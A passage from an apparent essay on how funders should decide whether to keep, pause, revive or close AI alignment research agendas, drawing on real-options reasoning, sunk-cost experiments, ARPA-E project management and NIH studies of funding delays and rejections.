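| Worth of the revived agenda | Cold restart cost | Cold restart time | Chance a year of running out of time | Most to pay for upkeep a year |
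|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8m | $12m | any | none | $0.6m |
| $20m | $12m | any | none | $1.0m |
| $20m | $12m | 3 years | 20% | $1.8m |
| $40m | $12m | 3 years | 20% | $2.8m |
| $20m | $4m | 6 months | 20% | $0.4m |

The table assumes throughout that q is 0.1 and a warm restart costs $2 million.

The deadline makes the core more valuable if the event arrives, but makes the event less likely to arrive in time. With these rates, the deadline comes first in two cases out of three. The limit on yearly upkeep does not change, because the payments also end at the deadline. But the total value of a warm core is modest. For an agenda worth $20 million, a core that costs $1 million a year has an expected gain of $0.8 million a year for an average of 3.3 years, or about $2.7 million.

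Suppose a funder expects transformative AI in a particular year, five years away, and a cold restart takes three years. If an event in the first two years justifies restarting the agenda, there is time for a cold restart but little time for research afterwards. After that, only a warm core could respond in time. In the last few months, even a warm core would achieve little, and the funder should stop supporting it.

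### What could revive an alignment agenda

A pause in AI development would give slow agendas time they otherwise lack. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the argument that safety work is probably better when done just before someone builds the dangerous system, so the best strategy might be to get as close as possible, then stop and do the safety work. If so, much of that work would have to begin at short notice. The warm core is most useful for a short pause, because a three-year cold restart would not finish within a two-year pause. A fifteen-year pause would leave time to rebuild almost any agenda from the written record.

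A new tool could revive an agenda that stalled because nobody could run the right experiment. For instance, a team may have a theory of how models represent goals but no way to test it on a large model. If another laboratory releases software that traces those representations cheaply, the team could test its theory within weeks. The new tool raises λ, the breakthrough rate, and therefore W. It doesn't help an agenda whose central assumption is known to be false.

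Many alignment researchers hope for cheap AI research labour, but its effect on the rule is mixed. If AI systems could do most of a junior researcher's work, many dormant agendas would become worth trying. But the same systems might read the old papers, rebuild the code and bring a cold restart down to $4 million and six months. As the last row of the table shows, the limit on upkeep would then fall from $1.8 million to about $0.4 million. Even if cheap AI labour were three times as likely to arrive, the limit would be only about $1.2 million. How far AI systems would lower the cost of a restart is uncertain. If they can't supply the unwritten know-how, the cost stays high and the warm core keeps its value.

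The least predictable trigger for a restart is a result from elsewhere. A mathematician with no interest in AI might prove the theorem on which an agenda was stuck, but if everyone who understood the agenda has left the field, the connection may go unnoticed. This is a good reason to pay at least one former member to keep up with the literature for a few days a month, which costs far less than a warm core.

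The rates of separate events add up. Four events, each with a 2.5 per cent chance per year, give a combined annual rate q of about 0.1, or roughly a 39 per cent chance that at least one occurs within five years. Few grantmakers could defend the 2.5 per cent figure, but they can at least name the events. "The field may come round to this approach" is too vague to count as an event, because nobody could say when it had happened.

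### Whether option value can justify keeping anything

One objection is that every closed agenda might become useful one day, so a funder who takes option value seriously will never give up any of them. Arb Research's review covers about 70 agendas. If half of them went dormant and each kept a warm core of three people, more than 100 researchers would be waiting for a restart. Each core might still pass the test on its own, given a slightly generous q.

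The rule protects a funder from inflated claims about W only when there is no deadline. With a deadline, the late restart loses 45 per cent of W whatever its size, so the limit on upkeep rises with W. If W is $2 billion, as in the earlier example of the agenda on eliciting latent knowledge, the limit is about $91 million a year. No warm core costs that much, so any request would meet the rule. A funder who believes W is that large should probably ask why the agenda is dormant.

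Management researchers have debated a similar risk in companies. Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) examined whether managers who put more resources into troubled software projects are sometimes responding rationally to real options in those projects, a behaviour most earlier research had treated as irrational. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) considers whether unconstrained options encourage people to put money into failing projects, and places the danger mainly outside unregulated for-profit organisations. A foundation is exposed to that danger, since it is not a for-profit organisation and has no shareholders or creditors to force a closure. The article also argues that managers need flexibility over when to exercise an option if returns are volatile. But flexibility also lets a funder postpone giving up the option year after year, so a foundation probably needs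 firmer conditions than a company does, with the events and a review date in writing before the first payment.

A period without a reviving event is also evidence about q. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that such events arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year or of 0.02. Its average estimate is 0.11, which in the example without a deadline justifies spending up to $1.1 million a year on upkeep. After five years without an event, the estimate falls to about 0.07 and the limit on upkeep to about $0.7 million. After ten years, the estimate is a little under 0.05 and the limit is less than half a million. The option therefore has an end date. If no event occurs, a core that costs $0.8 million a year should close before the fifth year ends. The same reasoning lowered p when an active agenda produced nothing.

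### Whether programmes are easier to stop or to start

A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that some safety research might do harm by making AI companies readier to deploy unsafe systems, but recommended continuing it while its value was uncertain, arguing that stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, because once people earn their living from an activity, it can be very hard to end, especially if outsiders find it harder than the experts do to judge whether it is worthwhile. An anonymous participant called this very reasonable.

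The two were mostly talking about different costs. Starting a programme is hard because a funder must find people and give them time to learn, which are the costs behind K′ and T. Stopping one is hard because a grantmaker has to tell a team she likes that its work is over, and the only people who fully understand the work are the ones who will lose their jobs. The same agenda can have both problems. In Dixit's model the first is an entry cost and the second an exit cost, and each widens the gap between the two thresholds. Funders should be slow to close existing agendas if starting is the harder part, and slower to start new ones, including warm cores, if stopping is.

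A warm core can be hard to end despite its small size, because it isn't meant to produce results, so a year without them gives the funder no occasion to reconsider. The expected gain in the deadline example was about $2.7 million, and three unnecessary years at $1 million a year would use up all of it. If the commenter is right about how funders behave, many warm cores that pass the upkeep test will still lose money.

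A funder can partly guard against this by asking the core members once a year to reproduce one of the agenda's main results within a month, using only their own records. If they can't, restarting from the core would cost nearly as much as restarting from nothing, and there is no longer any reason to pay for the core.

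## Experiments and investment records on sunk-cost bias

The rules for stopping and for upkeep both assume that a funder can ignore the money already spent on an agenda. Experiments suggest that many people put more money into a losing project because they have already put money into it, and in some studies they do so mainly when they made the first decision themselves. No published study appears to have looked for either tendency among AI safety funders, so the evidence comes from students, managers, venture capitalists and drug companies.

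### The founding experiments

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play investing a company's money, and varied whether they were responsible for the first investment and whether it had turned out well or badly. Students responsible for a failed investment put more new money into it than students whose own first choice had succeeded. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) summarised the research that followed. Managers who get bad news about an investment give it more money if they made the original decision than if a colleague did, and the usual explanation is that they want to justify themselves. A programme officer deciding whether to renew a grant she chose is in much the same position.

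In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Ticket stubs showed that over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Since the prices were assigned at random, the groups should have expected to enjoy the plays equally. The full-price group seem to have gone more often to get their money's worth.

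This season-ticket experiment is the most famous evidence from real spending, but it is rather thin. Only 54 people remained after the experimenters excluded six who were buying as couples. The groups did not differ significantly in attendance over the last five plays, and an analysis of the whole season found no effect of price. The difference in the first half passed only a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. Oddly, $2 off had the same effect as $7 off.

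The other experiments in the paper were questionnaires. In the one closest to research funding, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last tenth of the budget. Another group read that the airline had spent nothing yet and that an employee had suggested spending $1 million on such a plane, with the same rival on the market. Only 10 of the 60 students in this group agreed.

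The gap is large, but sunk cost may not explain all of it, because the two groups were offered different things. The first president gets a $10 million plane by spending the last $1 million, while the second gets only a $1 million plane for the same amount. Arkes and Blumer tried to correct for this by raising the employee's proposal to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed, but the president then had to spend $10 million as well. Nobody was offered a $10 million plane for $1 million without having already spent the other $9 million. Finishing was probably still a mistake, given the rival plane. A grantmaker faces the same ambiguity when a team that has spent three years on a tool asks for six more months to complete it.

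Past spending also made people more optimistic. Students who had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, compared with 34 per cent for those who hadn't. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism caused the decision to spend more or followed from it.

In the hypothetical $5 million rescue that illustrated the stopping rule, a funder whose estimates were always seven points too high would wait about 40 months without results instead of 15. The expected gain of $0.6 million would become an expected loss of about $0.7 million.

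In another questionnaire, students imagined having bought non-refundable tickets for both a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more, and chose which to take. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. When a different group imagined winning one of the same two trips in a radio contest, without paying anything, 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer took this as a sign that personal involvement might not matter much. But many students may equally have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, in which case sunk costs had little effect on their choice.

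### Replications and meta-analyses

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists that failure in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, alongside a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt that had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. So the claim that personal responsibility drives escalation, which much advice to organisations relies on, is uncertain.

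More studies support the broader sunk-cost effect. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies, to compare explanations for escalation from more than 35 years of research, of which sunk cost is only one. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) focused on money already spent. It pooled 100 effect sizes from work published between 1976 and 2013 and found a moderate average effect of 0.50 standard deviations.

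Roth and colleagues separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about whether to put more money into a project, which resemble grant renewals. For the second kind, the average effect size was 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.62. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who has already spent money will commit more than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 62 times in 100. That is a real tendency, but far short of the 41 out of 48 in the airline story.

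Results vary widely between studies. In a computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. In Zambia, households that paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 more results of zero to bring their average effect down to 0.2, so unpublished null results alone probably don't explain the effect. Its size among professionals is harder to judge because most studies use students and hypothetical scenarios. Of the 62 results on continuing a project, only three came from people who were not students and knew economics well.

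One of their findings bears on long-running agendas. The sunk-cost effect fades over time when people decide whether to use something they have paid for, but in project decisions it was strongest after a long delay between the first investment and the next. They suggest this is because time also feels like an investment. If so, an agenda in its eighth year would be harder to close than one in its second, even if both had cost the same.

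### Venture capitalists and drug companies

Venture capitalists have money at stake, compete with each other and invest in stages so that they can stop funding a company. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, interviewed them about how they decide and analysed records of American venture investments from 1989 to 2004. Firms became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, although expected returns declined from round to round. Guler attributes this partly to politics inside the firm and partly to pressure from co-investors and the limited partners, who supply the money.

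That should worry a philanthropic funder, because it has similar politics and no profits to correct its mistakes. AI safety funders often support the same organisations. A programme officer who thinks an agenda is finished may keep paying because a colleague championed it, or because withdrawing would leave another foundation with the whole bill. Neither reason is strictly a sunk cost, and thinking clearly about past spending would not remove either one.

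In a companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler found that a firm's experience in the industry and its distance from the company helped explain how it handled investments that were going badly, but not those that were going well. Signs of progress seem easier to interpret than signs of failure. If this carries over to grants, expert judgement matters most when a stalled agenda has little to show, and that is also when a grantmaker without a technical background is most likely to make a mistake.

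Drug trials suggest that an organisation with only one thing to work on is more likely to push ahead with a weak project. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms that had never developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from the first phase of trials to the second. The small firms' second-phase results were much less promising, and their candidates were less likely to reach the third phase or win approval. The pattern was stronger in small firms with plenty of cash.

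Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers are reluctant to give up their only viable drug, whereas managers with several drugs can drop a weak one. Managers with only one may have judged the odds correctly and continued because closing the project meant closing the company. A nonprofit built around one alignment agenda is in the same position, so its director's opinion that the work deserves another three years is weak evidence, even if she is honest. A concentrated rescue also gives her the kind of cash reserves that were associated with the worst persistence among drug firms. A funder could weaken the incentive to continue by letting the organisation keep part of the grant for a different project if it closes the agenda early.

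A programme officer with 20 grants is better placed, since she loses only one of them. She may instead fear that she will appear to have chosen badly, which is closer to the self-justification in Staw's experiment. A funder who suspects both problems needs separate measures to protect the nonprofit's staff from unemployment and the officer from embarrassment.

### When past spending is a good reason to continue

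Some persistence that looks like bias is sensible. Arkes and Blumer discuss Northcraft and Wolf's 1984 example of people waiting for a bus. The longer someone has waited, the sooner the bus is likely to come, so it can be rational to keep waiting. A research agenda is like this if it moves through known steps towards a finished tool or dataset. If breakthroughs arrive at random, as in the stopping rule, years without one make success less likely. A grantmaker can ask the team what remains to be done and how long each part should take. A team that can answer precisely has a stronger case for continuing.

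Reputation is another reason to continue. A funder who promises three years and stops after one will find it harder to persuade the next researcher to leave a secure job. That harm lies in the future, so a rational funder should count it. A small nonprofit that has put nearly all its money and staff time into one approach may also be unable to start another, which makes finishing the best choice left. This second argument hardly applies to the largest funders, whose budgets are growing.

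In each case, past spending matters because it has changed something about the future. The 1981 defence of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway lacked such a reason. One senator said that ending a project that had already cost $1.1 billion would be an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' money. People who want funding can exploit this reasoning. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground before opponents could challenge the licence, since by then no one would stop construction. A research team could unintentionally do the same by spending its first year's grant on hardware that only its own agenda can use.

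### Quitting too early

Heath (1995) counts ignoring sunk costs among the most basic rules in economics. Experiments have found people breaking it in both directions, with some continuing because of what they have already spent and others quitting earlier because of it. A plausible reason for quitting earlier is that people set a budget for a purpose and end the project when the budget runs out. A foundation that says "we have given this agenda $3 million, and that is enough" is basing its decision on past spending just as much as one that continues because it has already spent so much.

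Most experiments on escalation cannot detect quitting too early, because they give participants a failing project and count every decision to continue as a mistake, so someone who always quit would get a perfect score. Funders can be abrupt, as when Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI programme in the middle of a competition.

Whether excess optimism or excess pessimism costs a funder more depends on what a first result would lead to. In the invented $5 million example, a funder seven points too pessimistic would never begin the rescue and would lose an expected gain of $0.6 million, about half of what the optimist's delay costs. But if a first success would open the way to many others, the funder should wait 6.75 years, and quitting after 15 months would lose about $12 million in expected value, with interest at 10 per cent. A foundation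 that trains its staff only to resist escalation may therefore do the most damage to young agendas that need patience.

### Testing the remedies

Teaching people about sunk costs has a poor record of reducing the bias. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester, and 20 of them chose the expensive trip. Of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics, 22 chose it. Roth and colleagues also found no significant benefit from familiarity with economics. A few individual studies did find a benefit, including one in which accountants and business students judged a property project better than psychology students. Knowing about the fallacy probably doesn't protect grantmakers much.

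Staw and Ross advised companies to hand a failing project to someone who had not started it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Participants read that the company had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget pursuing a sale that now seemed lost. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of recovering the full $100,000. Stopping would lose $60,000, while continuing would lose $80,000 on average.

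Of the 60 managers asked to imagine that they had authorised the spending, 30 chose to continue, as did 26 of the 58 asked to imagine that a predecessor had authorised it. Changing the decision-maker therefore hardly helped. Comments on the original decision mattered much more for the managers responsible for it. Of these, 21 of 31 continued after reading that their judgement had been good, compared with 9 of 29 after reading that it had been poor. The comments made no significant difference among managers who had inherited the project.

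The airline questionnaire also suggests that outsiders are prone to sunk-cost bias. When the story described a company in the third person, 37 of 58 students wanted it to finish the plane, compared with 41 of 48 when students imagined themselves as president and 2 of 37 when nothing had been spent. An independent reviewer who learns how much has been spent on an agenda may show most of the same bias. She would do better to read the proposal for the next two years before seeing any past budgets.

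Dunegan and colleagues concluded that companies should keep the original managers and present disappointing results harshly. But stopping was the right choice in their scenario, so the harsh comments may have produced caution instead of better judgement, and a cautious manager would also abandon a good project. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques and found that making bad outcomes less threatening was among the most effective. The two results may be compatible. Telling an officer that her original decision was wise can make the project look safer than it is, but telling her that closing it won't hurt her career gives her no reason to think it safer. A foundation could offer this second kind of reassurance by praising a well-reasoned closure in her annual review.

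Stopping criteria written in advance address the difficulty Guler identified, because signs of failure are easier to explain away once they arrive. A useful criterion specifies a result and a date. For example, by next June, the detection tool must beat a simple classifier on a model the team did not use to develop it. Staged financing already works this way. But for a theory that may take ten years, a criterion strict enough to stop anything will often stop it too soon. The team will also usually know better than the funder which targets are easy.

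A funder can also make the renewal compete with new applicants. The funder then has to decide whether it would start this agenda today, as in the employee's version of the airline question. The airline answers suggest how much difference this can make, though the funder should credit the existing team with the start-up costs that a newcomer would still have to pay. The officer then has to put a figure on that head start, which a colleague can challenge.

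No evidence from grantmaking supports any of these remedies, but a large funder could collect some at little cost. It could randomly assign half of its renewal decisions to an officer who had not made the original grant, ask every officer for a probability of useful results within two years, and compare the forecasts with what happened. If officers overrated their own grants by a consistent margin, the funder would know how much to subtract from their forecasts. The comparison could also show that officers underrated their own grants, an error that most of the experiments could not have detected.

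## Statistical studies of research that was cut, bridged or redirected

Research funders rarely run experiments on which grants they renew, so economists rely on natural experiments, such as a budget that passes late or an application that scores just below the funding cutoff. Nearly all of these studies concern American energy and biomedical research, which are far larger fields than AI safety.

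### How ARPA-E's managers handle weak projects

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds technology too risky for industry to support alone. Its programme directors, who usually serve three-year terms, can abandon a project, shrink it, or expand its budget or timeline. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, treat these choices as real options and use the agency's internal data to see how staff exercised them. An earlier version of their analysis supplied most of the figures in the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which covers the agency's first six years.

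The average award was $2.3 million. Every quarter the director meets the team and rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a decisive milestone and may not recover. ARPA-E (2024) warned grantees in its slides that its rating is "not always a carbon copy of your self-assessment". A funder who rates progress independently depends less on what the team chooses to report. That dependence was the weakness in Bergemann and Hege's model of staged finance.

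The ratings were fairly stable from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Directors ended 25 of the 440 completed projects early, or about 6 per cent. All but three of the 25 were rated red in their last quarter, and missed milestones were the most common reason for stopping. But about 39 per cent of projects had at least one red quarter, and roughly six in seven of those ran to term even if all 25 closures were among them. Some recovered after several red quarters in a row. If each quarter's change in rating were independent of earlier ones, about one red project in five would stay red throughout the next year. A funder could reasonably treat a full year of red ratings as a much worse sign than a single red quarter.

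Most interventions were generous, and the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. At least 45 per cent of projects also had a milestone added or removed. This makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a project's rating can turn green when the team does better or when the director lowers the target. The National Academies committee could not tell which had happened, partly because the agency did not systematically record why milestones changed. A safety funder with written stopping criteria could avoid this problem by recording the reason for every change on the day it is made.

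In the 2020 paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that changes to projects were more sensitive to poor performance than to strong performance, so the reluctance to stop that Guler found among venture capitalists is not universal. Projects whose budget or timeline the staff had cut were also less likely to produce research outputs in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. For instance, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would be compared with one that had about $2 million from the start. This comparison accounts for the difference in money, but the staff may have correctly picked out weak projects, or the cut itself may have done damage by disrupting a plan that needed the full amount.

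Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can raise the productivity of public research money when a funder also accepts high risk at the start. ARPA-E accepts that risk, and 49 per cent of its projects would not have been selected on reviewers' average scores alone. Between two proposals with the same average, its directors were more likely to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about more. The National Academies found no sign that the low-scoring choices did worse, though few had finished. A funder that reliably stops failing projects can take a chance on a doubtful rescue, because a mistake uses up 15 months of funding instead of five years.

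The agency's staff turnover also bears on the advice to hand a failing project to someone who did not start it. About 70 per cent of projects changed programme director at least once. The analysts found no link between such a change and either early closure or a final rating of red or green, after allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. Directors leave mainly because their terms end, so a project's performance probably had little influence on whether its director changed. The result agrees with Dunegan and colleagues' experiment, in which a new decision-maker made little difference. With only 25 closures, though, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

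ARPA-E's methods suit some safety agendas better than others. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues write in a working paper that the ARPA model is best suited to mission-oriented research on technologies at the start of their S-curve, when progress is slow, before it speeds up and later levels off. Tools for detecting deception in models fit that description better than a theory of agency does. The methods also require an expert who can spend hours on each project every quarter, which is hard for a funder as short of staff as Coefficient to provide.

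### When renewed money arrives late

The best evidence on interrupted funding comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its standard grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, and a biomedical scientist generally needs one to run an independent laboratory. About one in five renewal applications succeeds. Even when one does, the new money can come late because Congress has not passed a budget or the scientist had to resubmit.

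*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies laboratories whose R01 grants NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. It compares those that waited more than 30 days for their money with those that did not. About a fifth waited that long, and half of those waited 88 days or longer. The researchers matched university payments to tax records and compared how careers in each group changed after the grant expired, which removes any constant difference between the groups. The laboratories that waited were no weaker beforehand and had, if anything, published more. Because every laboratory won its renewal, the comparison excludes those that NIH judged not worth continuing.

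In laboratories with a single R01, a funding delay raised the chance that a staff member had no earnings in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40 per cent that lasted at least five years. For graduate students and postdocs, the chance rose by 6.1 points. Faculty, whose jobs are mostly protected by their universities, showed no change. About half of the people who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country, and most of them published less afterwards or stopped publishing. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 per cent less than peers whose funding was not interrupted, so few had moved to better jobs.

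Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. The damage apparently comes early, when nobody knows whether the money will come. In one of the six interviews that Tham and colleagues held, a laboratory head described a technician who had already moved to a new job when the funds arrived. An earlier paper, *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020), found that over the two years around a delay, laboratories spent over 20 per cent less in an average month and over 90 per cent less at the lowest point, with the reduction mainly in spending on staff.

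The loss is modest in absolute terms. A single-R01 laboratory in the study had about eight members, so 3 percentage points is about one person for every four laboratories whose funding was delayed. If an AI safety team of eight costs $200,000 a month, a three-month bridge grant costs $600,000. If preventing that loss were the grant's only effect, the funder would pay about $2.4 million for each person kept. The case for a bridge grant therefore rests mostly on the three months of work it buys and on keeping people who would otherwise have gone to other teams, who are not counted in the 3 per cent. The grant should also pay salaries. The laboratory heads said that university bridge money was rarely enough to keep people, and a grants administrator said universities were more willing to use it for one-off purchases such as equipment.

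A second funder may be better protection. In laboratories with more than one R01, a funding delay had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings, because the head could move salaries to the other grant. Many AI safety groups depend on Coefficient and probably lack this protection. A grant from another foundation would provide it only if that foundation decides independently, rather than ending its support when the larger funder does.

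Warning staff that their funding may end can also do damage. One laboratory head said that a union contract required her university to tell staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure, and Tham and colleagues point out that such notice can make people leave even when no gap follows. An orderly wind-down needs notice, but a funder that announces a doubt and takes six months to resolve it may lose the strongest researchers and renew a weaker team. It would do better to decide early and give long notice of the decision.

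An interruption in funding would probably have different effects in AI safety. A biomedical postdoc whose grant lapses may have nowhere else to use her skills, whereas a machine-learning engineer can often join an AI company within weeks, at higher pay. She might be better off, but safety research would lose her. The field would also find such losses hard to measure. To detect a rise from 7.5 to 10.5 per cent, roughly what Tham and colleagues found, a study would need about 1,400 people in interrupted teams and as many in uninterrupted ones.

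The mass termination of American federal research grants in 2025 was harsher than any late renewal. Agencies cancelled grants partway through, leaving staff with little notice and no approved renewal to wait for. As one of Tham and colleagues' interviewees put it, good people normally "get picked up by other labs", but many laboratories lost money at the same time, and a laboratory that has lost its own grant can't hire them. Five-year career records like those in the R01 study won't exist for the 2025 cancellations until 2030. Meanwhile, trainees seem likely to suffer most, since they suffered most from renewal delays that averaged a few months and ended in funding.

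A cancellation like the federal one is a poor guide to the effects of an orderly wind-down. If a foundation closes one agenda with nine months' pay while related groups are hiring, most of the staff can find other work in the field. The collapse of FTX was more like the federal case because it hit many safety groups at once.

### After a narrow rejection

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examines the effect of being refused funding, whereas Tham and colleagues studied people whose laboratories eventually got their money. The 2019 study followed junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005 and scored just above or just below the funding line. Before the decision, the two groups were indistinguishable on every measure the researchers had. Only the group above the line then received the grants, which averaged $1.3 million over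 five years.

The rejected scientists were more likely to leave the NIH system. A year later the near-miss group had 11.2 per cent fewer people active in it, and the researchers estimate that one near miss meant a 12.6 per cent chance of leaving it permanently within ten years. Those who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, but 16.1 per cent of their papers in the first five years were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, against 13.3 per cent of the near-win papers. A similar gap remained in the second five years.

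Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-misses did better because rejection drove out the less able researchers. They removed near-winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. The near-misses still came out ahead, even though this choice favoured the winners. Because NIH does not follow its funding line exactly, the researchers also used a method that relies only on which side of the line a score fell. It again favoured the near-misses, though the result was only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

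If 89 people remained in the near-miss group for every 100 in the other group, and each published equally often, the hit rates imply that the rejected group as a whole wrote about 7 per cent more highly cited papers. By that measure, NIH lost nothing by rejecting them and could spend the money for their first grants on someone else. This rough calculation ignores whatever the leavers would have discovered, and citations are an imperfect measure of value.

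This offers limited reassurance to a funder who closes agendas, because the near-misses were people whom reviewers thought nearly good enough and whom NIH invited to try again. They had caught up in NIH funding by the second five years, whereas a safety researcher whose main funder has left may find only one or two others to ask. The study also gives little support to the idea that rejection helps by forcing people off bad ideas. Wang and colleagues checked whether the near-misses had changed direction, attempted more novel work or found better collaborators, and none of these explained the difference. The only hint was that near-misses tended to move into fashionable topics, but the gap remained after allowing for this. The researchers suspect that effort or determination, which their data could not show, played a part.

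### Patient funding and large grants

The strongest evidence for patience comes from scientists who were already doing well. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity that tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have more specific aims and shorter reviews, and stop at once if they are not renewed. According to MIT News, the study followed until 2006 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of MERIT awards, which NIH gives to especially promising projects.

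The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and they began using new keywords, which suggests that they explored new subjects. The study gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records resembled those of the HHMI group, and it measured changes over time. It could not adjust for promise that HHMI's selectors saw but the records did not show. The award also brings money, prestige and freedom together, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerance for failure.

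The larger problem with applying the HHMI results to a stalled agenda is that HHMI picks people with outstanding records. The results support leaving an excellent researcher alone through three bad years, but they are little evidence about a team that has never had a good year. The difference between the HHMI and ARPA-E approaches may reflect the kind of work being funded more than which approach is better. According to the economic theory behind the HHMI study, a funder who wants incremental improvement should pay for short-term results and stop quickly, while one who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and wait. Tham and colleagues cite this literature with approval but add that how far it applies in science is still unclear.

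A concentrated rescue also assumes that one large grant does more than several small ones. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed the studies of that question in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* and lean towards spreading money more widely, but in Research Professional News they say that the results are not clear-cut and that many of the studies have flaws. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) concluded that each further dollar to the same researcher adds less than the last.

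Most such studies compare researchers who already have different amounts of money, so the effects of ability and funding are hard to separate. More able researchers get larger grants, which should make concentrating funding on fewer researchers look better than it is. The studies find diminishing returns despite this bias, which makes the finding fairly persuasive, at least for researchers who already have enough to work with.

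In a group below critical mass, each added person might add more than the last, but average results for well-funded biologists cannot show whether that happens. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimate that allocating current research money better could raise output by the same amount as a 40 per cent increase in the total budget. They also find that the gap between what a researcher has and what would be best for her is often large and difficult to predict. If so, rules such as "fund large groups" or "spread the money" would miss much of the gain, and a funder would have to find out what each group is short of.

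These studies measure output per dollar, but the largest AI safety funders are shorter of researchers than of money. If a team's budget doubles from $2 million to $4 million, and the extra computing and an administrator raise its output by 40 per cent, output per dollar falls by 30 per cent while output per researcher rises by 40 per cent. A funder with money to spare might reasonably accept that trade-off. If the extra $2 million instead hires five researchers away from other safety teams, the diminishing returns apply to people as well, and the rescue looks much worse.

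### The cost of changing direction

Closing an agenda frees researchers for other work only if they can do that work well. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, published by Hill and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, is the main study of this. They measure how far a researcher has moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier papers. A topologist who cites her usual journals in the usual proportions has hardly moved, while one who cites none of them has moved as far as the scale allows. Across millions of papers and patents, the impact of new work falls steeply as this distance grows, which Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty.

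Scientists who change subjects may differ from those who don't, and some change because their work was already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events that drew scientists into new subjects, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a substantial penalty there as well. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review commissioned by The Unjournal, praises the data but finds the benefits of pivoting under-explored. It also raises other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences, and questions measuring pivots by journal instead of by field. A journal-based measure would miss much AI safety work, which often appears as preprints and forum posts.

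*Become a better you* (2021), an earlier paper, reached nearly the opposite result. It compares the average citations of each scientist's later papers with those of her earlier ones, and finds that the further scientists had moved from their earlier subjects, the more likely they were to have improved. The pattern held after checks for moves into more highly cited subjects. But a scientist who changed subject, published nothing and quit has no later papers to compare, so the method favours successful moves. It also compares each scientist with her own past, and someone with a poor past has more room to improve. Hill and colleagues instead measure the impact of each new paper. Both findings could hold if the first papers after a move are weak and the people who persist eventually do well.

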